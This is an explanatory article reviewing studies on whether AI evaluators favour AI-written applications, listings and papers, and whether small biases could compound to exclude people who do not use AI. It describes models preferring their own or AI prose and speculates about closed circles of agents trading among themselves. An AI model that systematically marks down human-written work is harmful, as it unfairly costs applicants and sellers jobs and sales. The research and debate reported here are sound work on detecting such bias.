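# How small AI-favoring biases could compound into large disadvantages for unassisted people

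## What is the argument that small preferences for AI could add up to exclusion?

Employers and retailers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score job applications, rank goods and answer complaints, often before an employee has looked at any of them. In experiments, such systems have tended to pick AI-written text over a person's own writing on the same subject. Some researchers worry that if people who don't use AI face this preference repeatedly, even small losses could add up and shut them out of jobs, sales and services. Experiments have measured the preference, but its cumulative effect is conjecture.

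Suppose that Denise, a bookkeeper, writes everything herself. In one week she applies for a job, lists a second-hand desk for sale online and complains to a shop about a missing refund. The employer's software handles her application first. According to *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, such software usually searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives it a score or a rank. A high score may get Denise an interview. If she falls below the employer's threshold, the system may reject her before a recruiter sees what she wrote.

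A shopping agent, a program that searches and compares goods for a buyer, reads Denise's listing for her desk. Her complaint goes to an AI customer service agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance from the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, lists customer queries and refunds among the business uses of such agents. Nobody designed these systems to check whether Denise used AI. But if each of them rates her writing slightly lower, she is put at a small disadvantage three times in a week and has no way of noticing.

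Something like the job application has already happened on real products. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes an early 2026 trial of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group submitted human-written CVs and generic ChatGPT ones for the same posts. The ChatGPT CVs scored higher on both platforms, even with a placeholder where the candidate's degree should have been. For a technologist's post, Talenteria gave the human-written CV between 1.9 and 3.3 points out of ten and the ChatGPT one between 4.4 and 4.57. The test was small, covering two posts, and it does not show that the platforms favor AI prose as such. ChatGPT had built its CVs from the wording of the job description, so keyword matching could explain the gap. Talenteria also says it has since moved to newer models and changed its scoring.

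### Language models, screening and agents

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. With further training, it can draft a letter, answer a question or pick the better of two letters. ChatGPT runs on language models.

Automated screening means using software to score, rank or filter what people submit. It predates language models, and even a program that counts keywords can do it. But a language model can also respond to a text's overall style, including features nobody told it to look for.

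An AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal. Users often state the goal in ordinary language, and developers give the agent tools such as memory and a web browser, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes this as a change from using tools to delegating outcomes. A chatbot can suggest a desk for the customer to buy, whereas an agent might compare desks, choose one and pay for it. How much an agent does alone is a design choice. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* notes that some agents pause for approval before each action while others carry out entire workflows unsupervised.

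The argument about exclusion concerns three parties, and a good deal of confusion comes from merging two of them:

- An unassisted person writes, applies, bargains or searches without an AI system's help, by choice or for lack of access. Denise is one.
- An AI-assisted person uses AI to write or act but remains the one who applies, sells or buys. Denise's neighbor, who has a chatbot redraft her application and then sends it under her own name, is in this position.
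- An autonomous agent does the applying, selling or buying itself, on behalf of a person or a company.

An AI-favoring bias is a tendency of an AI decision-maker to choose AI-written material, or AI counterparts, more often than their merit warrants. If the neighbor's redrafted application is easier to follow and brings out experience that her own draft buried, an employer can prefer it without being biased.

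### The argument in five premises

The fullest early statement of the argument is in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a preprint of the same work, had already suggested that moderate discrimination by language models might produce "strong stratification and segregation". The argument needs five premises, though neither version lists them.

1. AI decision-makers favor AI-made material or AI counterparts. Laurito and colleagues report this for language models choosing among products, academic papers and films on the strength of their descriptions. How strong is the preference in a single decision? And does it still show in hiring, in search results and in purchasing, where experience, relevance and price count as well as prose?

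2. They make many decisions in a row about the same person. The ICO's *Key findings*, which draw on talks with more than 30 employers, place automated tools mostly at the start of recruitment, before a candidate deals with anyone directly, and mostly in roles that attract many applicants or people early in their careers. One of its examples is a yearly recruitment drive with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. A graduate looking for a first job may therefore meet one automated screen after another. Use is patchy, though: some employers were only running pilots, and a few had given automation up. The number of screens a person really passes through matters a great deal to how small disadvantages multiply over successive decisions.

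3. The losses do not cancel out. Talenteria scored one and the same CV for a legal post anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 in Privacy International's trial. That is unfair to whoever draws the 5.5, but luck of this sort tends to even out over many applications, and a lean that always goes the same way does not. One loss can also bring on the next, a process known as cumulative disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues name several routes. Missed sales and lower pay leave people with less capital. Agents that prefer to deal with agents may form networks with few people in them. And once two groups differ in their results, a decision-maker can treat membership of the weaker group as accurate evidence of poor prospects, which widens the gap again. Checking any of this takes a way to measure exclusion across many AI systems at once, because no single employer sees a candidate's other rejections.

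4. Some people cannot or will not use AI. If everyone had the same help, a preference for AI-written text would have nobody left to disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues expect access to depend on money and also on social and cultural capital, roughly the contacts and know-how that let a person find a good tool and use it well. So it matters who can get a capable agent and who cannot, and whether people who would sooner do without one come to feel that they have no choice.

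5. Nothing corrects the process. Several things might. A firm that turns away good candidates because of their prose style pays for it, and on one classic economic model perfect competition wipes out the effect of biased employers over time; later models, with more friction in the market, allow the bias to last. The law offers another check. In the UK, people can contest a decision that software made alone and ask for a human to look again. The ICO found, however, that many employers did not think they were making automated decisions at all and so had not put the required safeguards in place. Many had not fully assessed whether their tools produced biased outcomes, although a few ran regular reviews. Whether market competition would remove the preference is one open question here, and whether guaranteed human channels or publicly provided agents would help is another.

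Laurito and colleagues measured only the first of these. They base the rest on other work, much of it economic research on racial discrimination, and present the result as a possibility. The ICO's findings support the claim that automated screens are common at the entrance to some careers, but the regulator looked at how employers organize recruitment and did not study what happened to applicants. The argument also needs all five to hold before it leads to exclusion. If the preference is real but a person meets it only now and then, the result is an occasional injustice. If it recurs but employers find and fix it within a year or two, the disadvantage lasts only that long.

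### Two scenarios: a gate tax and a closed circle of agents

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the harm might arise. In the scenario they call conservative, AI remains an assistant. Firms and institutions use language models to process large volumes of applications, offers and proposals, and these models favor text that another up-to-date model helped write. People then have to buy writing help just to avoid being marked down. The paper calls this price a "gate tax".

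People who do not pay the tax lose opportunities, while those who pay it only regain the position they would have held under an unbiased evaluator. If Denise buys a subscription and runs her application through it, the employer learns no more about her bookkeeping than before. Laurito and colleagues call this an economic distortion for society at large, apart from the injustice to individuals.

It is harder to say how heavy the tax would be. If a free chatbot were enough to get past the evaluator, the tax would be some time and know-how, plus whatever a person loses by no longer sounding like herself. The disadvantage would be greatest if evaluators favored text from the newest and most expensive models in particular, as Laurito and colleagues predict. They also concede that AI help could widen existing divides without any bias, simply by making applications better. Unequal access would still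 be a problem in that case, but there would be no defect in the evaluator to fix.

In the other scenario, which they label speculative, agents or companies built closely around their own models act independently in the economy, and the best models are no longer open to the public. A preference for AI-made communications could then lead these agents to deal increasingly with one another. A company's purchasing agent asks for bids on its bookkeeping, and other companies' selling agents answer in prose that it rates highly. It rates Denise's offer a little lower each time. A chatbot subscription does not help her, because she cannot buy access to the models behind the winning bids.

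Parts of this already exist. A Stanford HAI brief lists seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that have built proprietary agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Proprietary agents can still be open to the public, and the brief notes that open-source agents are on the market too. In March 2026 the CMA found that most deployments were bounded and cautious, with agents having limited authority in dealings with consumers and frequently handing over to human staff. People are still preparing for an economy in which most dealings are between agents. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes US congressman Bill Foster, who asked how to think about a transition to finances in which most transactions happen through agents and worried about whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong.

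Some writers extend the idea of a closed circle of agents to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

### Unassisted people and humans as a class

Laurito and colleagues write of discrimination against "humans as a class", which does not quite describe their assistant scenario because its winners are human too. When the employer's software prefers the neighbor's application to Denise's, the neighbor gains what Denise loses. Humans as a class are worse off only if AI decision-makers favor AI counterparts over people in general, including people who have all the AI help they want.

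The experiments in *AI–AI bias* varied who had written a text, so their results apply directly to unassisted people and only by extension to everyone else. Two later studies come closer to testing the wider claim because they told models who was human, and neither found plain hostility to people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put 64 simulated agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between members. The agents favored their own group when everyone was an agent, but the favoritism vanished when the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

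Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 openly available models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given, and counted how often each model gave up its own answer to follow them. The models switched 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistant" and 11.8% when they were labeled "human participant". Only the increase for the AI label was statistically significant, so the models trusted AI participants more than unlabeled ones but did not trust human participants measurably less. Soffer and colleagues point out, however, that the models may have assumed the unlabeled participants were human. The extra trust in AI mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

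This is only modestly reassuring. When two candidates compete for one job, extra credit for one hurts the other as much as a penalty would. Neither study involved hiring or buying. An explicit label also differs from a writing style, so a model might be fair to anyone it knows is human and still give lower marks to the way humans write.

The group at risk could also be narrower than all unassisted people. Laurito and colleagues leave open whether the models respond to something specific to human prose or to familiar signals of class, race or nationality, which appear in some people's writing and which AI prose tends to lack. If the models respond to these social signals, their preference reflects an existing prejudice and might most disadvantage the people with the least access to the best models.

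The right remedy depends on which of these harms is real. Unassisted people would gain from an evaluator that ignores style, free writing tools, or a human channel, meaning a way to reach a human at an institution without using AI. If agents prefer other agents as partners, better writing tools would change little, and people would need capable agents of their own or rules that require companies to keep dealing with them directly. If the problem is social prejudice, auditors would have to compare how an evaluator treats different groups of human writers, because a test that compares human text with AI text cannot show this.

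## How strongly do AI systems favor AI-made material in a single decision?

The measured preference for AI-made material ranges from very strong to none. In the experiments that started the debate, language models picked the AI-written product description nearly nine times in ten, while people picked it about one time in three. Results varied widely in later tests with other kinds of text and newer models, and in one of these tests, models chose AI prose slightly less often than people did.

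### Products, papers and films

*AI-AI Bias*, by Laurito and colleagues, used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item already had a human-written description (a sales listing, an abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary). A language model then wrote a competing description of each.

The researchers tried to give the writing model the facts without the human wording. For products, GPT-4 reduced the listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model read everything except the abstract. The researchers also set a word limit for the abstracts, because without one they were two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, the model had only the title and year.

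The same five models wrote the AI texts and made the choices: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts resembled ordinary requests to an assistant, such as which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review. The model received each pair of texts twice, once in each order. Nobody told the models that a machine had written one text in each pair.

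Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices for the texts written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also didn't know who had written each text.

| Item | Writer of the AI text | Models choosing it | People choosing it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
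| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Products show by far the largest gap, and GPT-4's writing produced a larger gap than GPT-3.5's on every kind of item.

### Why the human rate matters

A model that picks the AI-written abstract 78% of the time is not necessarily biased, because GPT-4 may write clearer abstracts than many scientists do. If the AI-written abstracts gave good reasons to choose a paper, people should prefer them too. Laurito and colleagues therefore use the human rate, here 61%, as a plausible upper limit on how much of the preference could reflect real quality. Only the model's preference beyond that rate, here 17 percentage points, counts as bias.

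In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Yu (2025) doubted that the two kinds of text were equally good. Amateur writing can be less polished than a model's even when the substance is the same. Yu also suggested that the models were responding to surface style rather than recognizing an AI author.

In their *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered that experts had typically written the listings and abstracts, since sellers often hire professionals and researchers work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that style might trigger the preference, possibly through a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes the product itself seem better. They still regard that as an error, because the prose is not evidence about the product.

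This answer works better for products than for papers, because an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing and a reader can fairly infer something from it. Laurito and colleagues made this point in the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, where they called the evidence of discrimination inconclusive for papers.

The human rate is also an average of only six raters per category, so one person with unusual taste can move it by several points. That could account for much of the 12-point gap on films, but hardly for the 53-point gap on products.

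Undecided answers also complicate the comparison between humans and models. In the preprint, raters chose GPT-3.5's abstract 114 times and the human one 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The preprint reports a human rate of 46%, which counts undecided answers as not choosing the AI text. Without those answers, the rate is 53%. The models' rates, however, exclude their invalid answers. If the published version follows the same rule, its gaps between models and humans are somewhat too large.

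Other readers have favored AI text more strongly than these raters did with the product descriptions. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared a model's answers with real ones from an online platform. They preferred the model's direct answers in 60.4% of comparisons, even though they found them less human-like in 93.3%. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had reworked, especially for clarity, although they chose the human original in a substantial share of cases. A model that chooses AI text 60% of the time may therefore favor it no more than an ordinary reader does.

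### First-item bias

Language models often favor whichever option comes first, a tendency called first-item bias. When the AI texts came from GPT-4, Laurito and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 chose the first product description just as often.

Because every pair appeared in both orders, this habit of picking the first option could not create a false preference for AI text, but it could make a real one look smaller. Suppose a model picks the first option in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. The AI text comes first half the time, so the model picks it at an overall rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. That rate looks nearly neutral, even though the model almost always favors AI text when it chooses by content.

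Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the published results from 21,828 valid choices in the original data and matched every figure, though the runs on papers contained 93 papers, not 100. Only 27 runs recorded which position the model chose, and in those, order alone decided a median of 40% of items. Some models favored the second text rather than the first. GPT-3.5, judging GPT-4's film summaries, chose the second about nine times in ten. Leaving out the items that order had decided changed a run's rate by an average of 14.5 points.

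The models' preference for AI prose was therefore probably stronger than the headline rates suggest. For someone in Denise's position, however, the headline rates are the relevant ones. If the software that compares her listing with another is also influenced by order, the order of the listings will sometimes help or hurt her regardless of how hers is written.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

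Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor text it wrote, would be a narrower problem than a general preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin tested for it by checking whether each model favored its own descriptions more than the other four models did. Pooled across the three kinds of item, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test could have missed a small effect, but probably not one much above four points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on its business.

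In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), AI judges also preferred AI summaries to human ones, including summaries by smaller models. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording.

A preference shared by all models is worse for Denise than self-preference. If each model favored only its own prose, a rival who used AI would have an advantage with some employers' systems but not others. With a shared preference, Denise's unassisted letter is at a disadvantage with all of them. Buying help would be simpler, though, because she wouldn't need to guess which model the employer uses.

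Current models may have less similar preferences than older ones did. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three recent models graded 90 AI-written texts on a ten-point scale. Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from its own model family 0.55 points higher than predicted from the texts' quality and how high it scores texts in general. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. The 90 texts included no human writing, so the scores cannot show whether any of these models favors AI writing over human writing.

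### Newer comparisons with human writing

None of the five models in the original experiments is recent, and Żatuchin's reanalysis covers only those five. Later comparisons of human and AI writing use different tasks, so they are not strict replications, but they show how widely the result holds.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) reports an especially lopsided result for literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an automated Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Elo is the system chess uses to turn wins and losses into a score, and by the usual chess formula, a lead of that size means winning practically every game. Nobody had calibrated the judge against the experts' verdicts, and it did much better on the narrower question of whether a draft covered the expected papers.

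AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) also gave AI-written research papers higher scores than matched human ones. The researchers showed the 15 pairs in which the AI paper led by the most to 13 annotators with graduate-level training, without saying who wrote each paper. The annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, the result shows that AI reviewers can badly misjudge papers, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

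The results for fiction are less dramatic. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and a language model rated 100 human stories and 100 AI stories on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. People's ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favored AI. The model scored AI stories higher on all 11.

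The average scores show a less uniform bias than that count suggests. On a five-point scale, the model rated AI stories 0.70 points higher than human stories for novelty, while people rated them 0.15 points higher. For overall creativity, the differences were nearly the same, at 0.10 points for the model and 0.11 for people. The model gave human stories 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, which left almost no room to rate AI stories higher.

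*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), a careful comparison, found no preference for AI style among models. It used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage. Without authorship information, 13 models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time and human participants chose it 55.3% of the time. The gap as *AI-AI Bias* defines it, the models' rate minus the humans' rate, is about minus six points.

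The task may explain the difference. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech, so judges had a specific criterion to apply. A model choosing between two descriptions of the same product has little to compare except the prose. Queneau is also a celebrated author, and his wordplay is harder to outdo than a sales listing.

### Is it a reaction to class or nationality?

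Laurito and colleagues could not tell whether models are biased against human prose itself or react to signs of an author's background. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested part of the second possibility in *Style over Substance?* (2026). They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, producing four versions of each. Two versions differed in features that linguists associate with native and non-native English, and the other two differed in how confident they sounded. Six models then reviewed the papers.

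Confident wording improved the reviews strongly and consistently. Native-sounding English had a much smaller effect, which varied by model. This counts against nationality as the main cause, at least in academic prose. But the non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, and the experiment did not test signs of class. It therefore provides little evidence about how models would judge a cover letter written in a hurry by somebody who learned English late.

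The result for confidence suggests another possible cause. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words and the confident ones had 0.8, although the scientific content was meant to stay the same. If AI-written pitches hedge less than pitches people write themselves, evaluators may be rewarding confidence, though nobody has shown that this explains the original product result.

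### Style versus label

Judges in the comparisons so far saw only the text, and they may choose quite differently when told who wrote it. Haverals and Martin tested the same passages with and without authorship labels. Without labels, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time. That rate fell to 29.8% with correct labels and rose to 64.1% with swapped labels, which presented the AI text as human. The labels shifted the models' choices by 34 points and people's by 14. On literary work, then, the models penalized text labeled as AI, whether or not the label was correct, but did not penalize unlabeled AI text.

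Popov found much smaller effects on current models by changing only a document's filename. He wrote four documents and sent each to three models under six filenames, such as "Document_from_ChatGPT" and "Document_from_Sergey", for 10,944 gradings in all. Compared with a neutral or non-Asian human name, an AI name lowered the score on a ten-point scale by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the 90 AI-written texts, all three models gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under human names than under AI names.

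A label can change a single document's score by more than these averages. With one text, a Claude filename raised Claude's score from 3.56 to 4.25. The advantage disappeared when Popov ran the model through different software, and the filename lowered the score when he uploaded real files. Because the effect depends so much on the setup, it is a poor basis for predicting what any particular employer's system will do.

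Favoring AI as a subject is different from favoring AI-made material. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked for advice in several fields repeatedly ranked AI-related options first. This bias might affect which career a chatbot recommends to Denise, but it would not lower the score of her own prose.

### Stated and revealed trust

Labels can also affect whom a model chooses for a job. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared what models said about humans and algorithms with what the models did. It tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in mid-2024.

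Each model first rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks that ranged from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 31 for Llama 3 70B. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap.

For six of the tasks, the models then had to delegate by betting an imaginary $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm. The researchers first showed them ten past predictions by each, together with the actual outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert was the more accurate one in half the trials. Over the whole experiment, a model that followed these track records would have bet on the expert and the algorithm equally often.

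The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether an offender would reoffend. The split was closest to even on heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and showed no preference in the rest. When the human had the better record, the smaller models still picked the algorithm about 68% of the time. To rule out the format as the cause, Bo and colleagues offered two algorithms instead, and the systematic preference disappeared.

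In January 2026, the researchers repeated the work with six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. These models were much better than the earlier ones at choosing the stronger predictor, and their remaining bias toward algorithms fell just short of statistical significance. Their stated trust ratings, however, had shifted toward algorithms. The average difference in trust was near zero, but the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict.

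This experiment concerns a different risk from the one in Denise's job application, which is that an agent looking for a bookkeeper might choose software over her despite her better record. The 2024 models were prone to that kind of mistake, while the newer ones made it much less often. The bets, Haverals and Martin's results, and the slight extra trust in AI participants that Soffer and colleagues found together suggest that the effect of an AI label depends on the task, since it hurt on literary style and helped on prediction.

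### What size of bias is reasonable to assume?

Human judges chose the human-written product description 64% of the time, while the models chose it 11% of the time. This 53-point gap is a high estimate because both descriptions were of the same product and the model had to choose one. When the options also differ in price or experience, a bias toward AI prose should change fewer decisions, so experiments on résumés and search rankings need separate treatment.

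In a close contest between texts of similar substance, a bias of 10 to 20 percentage points toward the AI-made text is a fair middle assumption. The gaps for papers and for GPT-4's film summaries fall in that range. A bias of that size would lower an unassisted person's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to between 30% and 40%.

The range of plausible bias also includes zero. The blind literary test found no preference for AI prose, and the newest models vary in how much they favor even their own writing. An estimate of long-run exclusion based only on the product figure would rest on models from 2024 or earlier and six human raters.

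## How much does the preference change who gets hired?

In simulated hiring, the tool used to write an application can determine most of a shortlist or affect only one or two candidates in 25. Much of the difference comes from whether the evaluator reads a full CV or only a short summary.

### How many employers and applicants use AI?

The usual figures come from companies that sell hiring products or help with CVs, and they are less precise than they sound. *AI is devaluing resumes, masking identify top talent, research finds* (Barth, 2026) reports a survey of 998 hiring leaders, run by a research firm and Criteria Corp, which sells pre-employment tests. Two-thirds of employers start by screening CVs, but that includes screening by people as well as software. In the same survey, 92% of recruiting leaders said AI-generated CVs were commonplace, which is their impression rather than a count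 of applicants.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) rely on two surveys by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing site. They cite the 2023 survey to say that a majority of job seekers use AI tools. The 2024 survey reported that seven in ten companies would use AI in hiring in 2025. That was a forecast, and "hiring" includes more than screening. The ICO found that use was patchy, which is also a reason to be cautious about the forecast.

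Denise can probably expect AI-assisted rivals for most jobs and an AI evaluator for some of them.

### The same candidate described twice

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared AI-written CV summaries with human-written ones. The researchers took 2,245 CVs that real job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. They removed the candidate's short self-description from the top of each CV and had a model write a new one, of 30 to 80 words, from the rest of the CV. They then gave the same model the old and new summaries in random order, without the work history or a job posting, and had it pick the stronger candidate.

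Eight of the nine models clearly favored their own summaries. Xu and colleagues measure this preference as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one. The difference for GPT-4o was 97.6 points, so it picked its own summary in almost 99 pairs out of 100.

The models may have preferred the AI summaries because they were better. To allow for this, the researchers used a regression that held constant each summary's length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV. The gap was then 67 to 82 points for six of the models, while the three smallest models had gaps of 28 points, 12 points and roughly zero. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time, not 82%, and a gap of 67 points means about 83%.

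Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare some of the summaries without knowing who wrote them. Even when people preferred the human summary, the three models in this test consistently chose their own. Only three people judged each comparison, with 30 pairs apiece, so this is supporting evidence at best.

A bigger problem is that the two summaries did not always contain the same facts. In one example from the paper, a job seeker wrote about a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and about solving network problems. GPT-4-turbo's summary listed a degree, a second language and high customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from elsewhere in the CV. Those extra facts are a good reason for an evaluator that sees only the summaries to choose GPT-4-turbo's, but an employer with the whole CV would have found them anyway. The regression can only partly correct for this difference in content.

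A second version of the experiment comes closer to isolating style, because the models polished the candidate's own summary and were told not to add or remove anything. The adjusted gaps for the same six models fell to between 47 and 69 points, with GPT-4o's dropping from 82 to 49. At those gaps, an unassisted applicant would win between 16% and 27% of contests against a polished copy of her own summary. That is still lower than the 30% to 40% that seemed a fair middle assumption from the experiments on papers and films.

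The term "self-preference" may also be too strong. When Xu and colleagues had models choose between their own summaries and another model's, the adjusted gaps in the original experiment were small, and some favored the other model. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models share similar preferences. No model in the experiment had to choose between a human summary and one by a different model, so we can't tell from it how much of the advantage Denise would get by using a different tool from the employer's.

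### From a preference to a shortlist

A model's preference between two summaries of the same person does not determine how it will choose among different people, so Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run, they drew five candidates and entered each of them twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the evaluator's own. The evaluator read all ten summaries and named four finalists. An unbiased evaluator would pick two of each kind on average.

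The evaluator's choice now depends on the differences between candidates as well as the preference for AI prose. Suppose the evaluator rates five candidates at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on substance and adds a fixed bonus to the AI version of each.

| Bonus for AI prose | AI version wins when both describe the same person | AI summaries among four finalists | Human summaries among four finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
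| 0.5 | Always | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | Always | 3 | 1 |
| 3.5 | Always | 4 | 0 |

In all three rows, a head-to-head test would find that the evaluator always prefers AI. Yet the smallest bonus leaves the shortlist evenly split, because it never lifts a weaker candidate over a stronger one. The test shows which way the evaluator leans but not how much this changes the shortlist, which depends on how large the bonus is compared with the differences between candidates.

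In the simulation, the three evaluators had unadjusted head-to-head gaps of 95 to 98 points and shortlisting gaps of 23 to 60 points. The shortlisting gaps were largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

Xu and colleagues report that AI-assisted candidates were "23% to 60% more likely" to make the shortlist. But their chart plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage, which suggests that these figures are percentage points. If the percentages are shares of the four places, a 60-point gap gives 3.2 places to AI summaries and 0.8 to human ones, so each AI summary has a 64% chance of selection and each human summary 16%. A 23-point gap means 49% against 31%. If "60% more likely" instead describes a relative increase, 49% against 31% is the largest gap in the study, not the smallest. This difference is large enough to affect any calculation based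 on these results.

The simulation also assumes that exactly half the pool uses AI and that all of those applicants use the evaluator's own model. In a real pool, Denise would lose more as the share of AI users rose, because more of her rivals would get the bonus. Four places for ten entries is also generous compared with the ICO's example, which has about a hundred applications per place. And the evaluator still sees only summaries, with no job posting to compare them with.

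### Reducing the bias in the evaluator

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text and to judge only the content. In the second, the evaluator voted in a panel with two small Llama models that had shown little preference. The table gives the gap in points, after the quality adjustment.

| Evaluator | No remedy | Instruction | Panel vote |
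|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction is easy to add and helped one model a great deal, but GPT-4o would still choose its own summary about 80% of the time. The panel appears to work much better, but some of that improvement could come from adding random votes. If the two small models voted at random, they would disagree half the time, leaving the decision to the main evaluator. The other half of the time, they would agree and decide the outcome at random. That alone would halve any gap, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o. A small model may show little preference because it is fair or because it can barely tell the summaries apart. The results cover only bias, so they do not show whether the panel still picks good candidates.

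Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose a different remedy for unequal access to AI, which they call a "two-ticket" scheme. The hiring software rewrites every CV and considers both the rewrite and the original. Denise would then get, without asking, much of what her neighbor gets from a chatbot. The employer would have to make sure the rewrites added nothing false.

### When every letter comes from a model

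Pagan and colleagues gave their evaluators more to read and found much smaller effects. They chose 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer. Each of eleven models then wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of the models run on a provider's servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, can run on a laptop and represent the tools of applicants who cannot pay.

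The nine server-based models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 four times, using the CV alone, the letter alone, or both, which produced 414,000 evaluations. Because an AI wrote every letter, the experiment compares one tool with another and does not directly test a letter that Denise writes herself.

When the evaluators read only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, the largest advantage of any writer. Those by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also had the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points, about a twentieth of the 2.25 points by which strong candidates outscored moderate ones on their CVs alone.

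The ranking of tools was not very stable either. GPT-4o-mini fell from second place to slightly below average when the CV was added, but the two laptop models were at the bottom in both conditions. Some evaluators still showed self-preference with the CV present. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference.

Even a small difference in scores can matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues used each evaluator's CV scores to split each pool into a top 25 and a bottom 25, then gave the top half letters from one model and the bottom half letters from another. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The mismatch in tools pushed an average of 1.8 strong candidates out of the top 25. About two others would have dropped out even if everyone had used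 the same tool, since letters shift some scores anyway. With the most sensitive evaluators, certain pairings displaced about 3.2 candidates.

This scenario is deliberately a worst case because it gives every strong candidate the worst tool. It also sets the cut-off at half the pool, and a stricter one might produce a different number. Someone without money could also use a free chatbot instead of a small laptop model.

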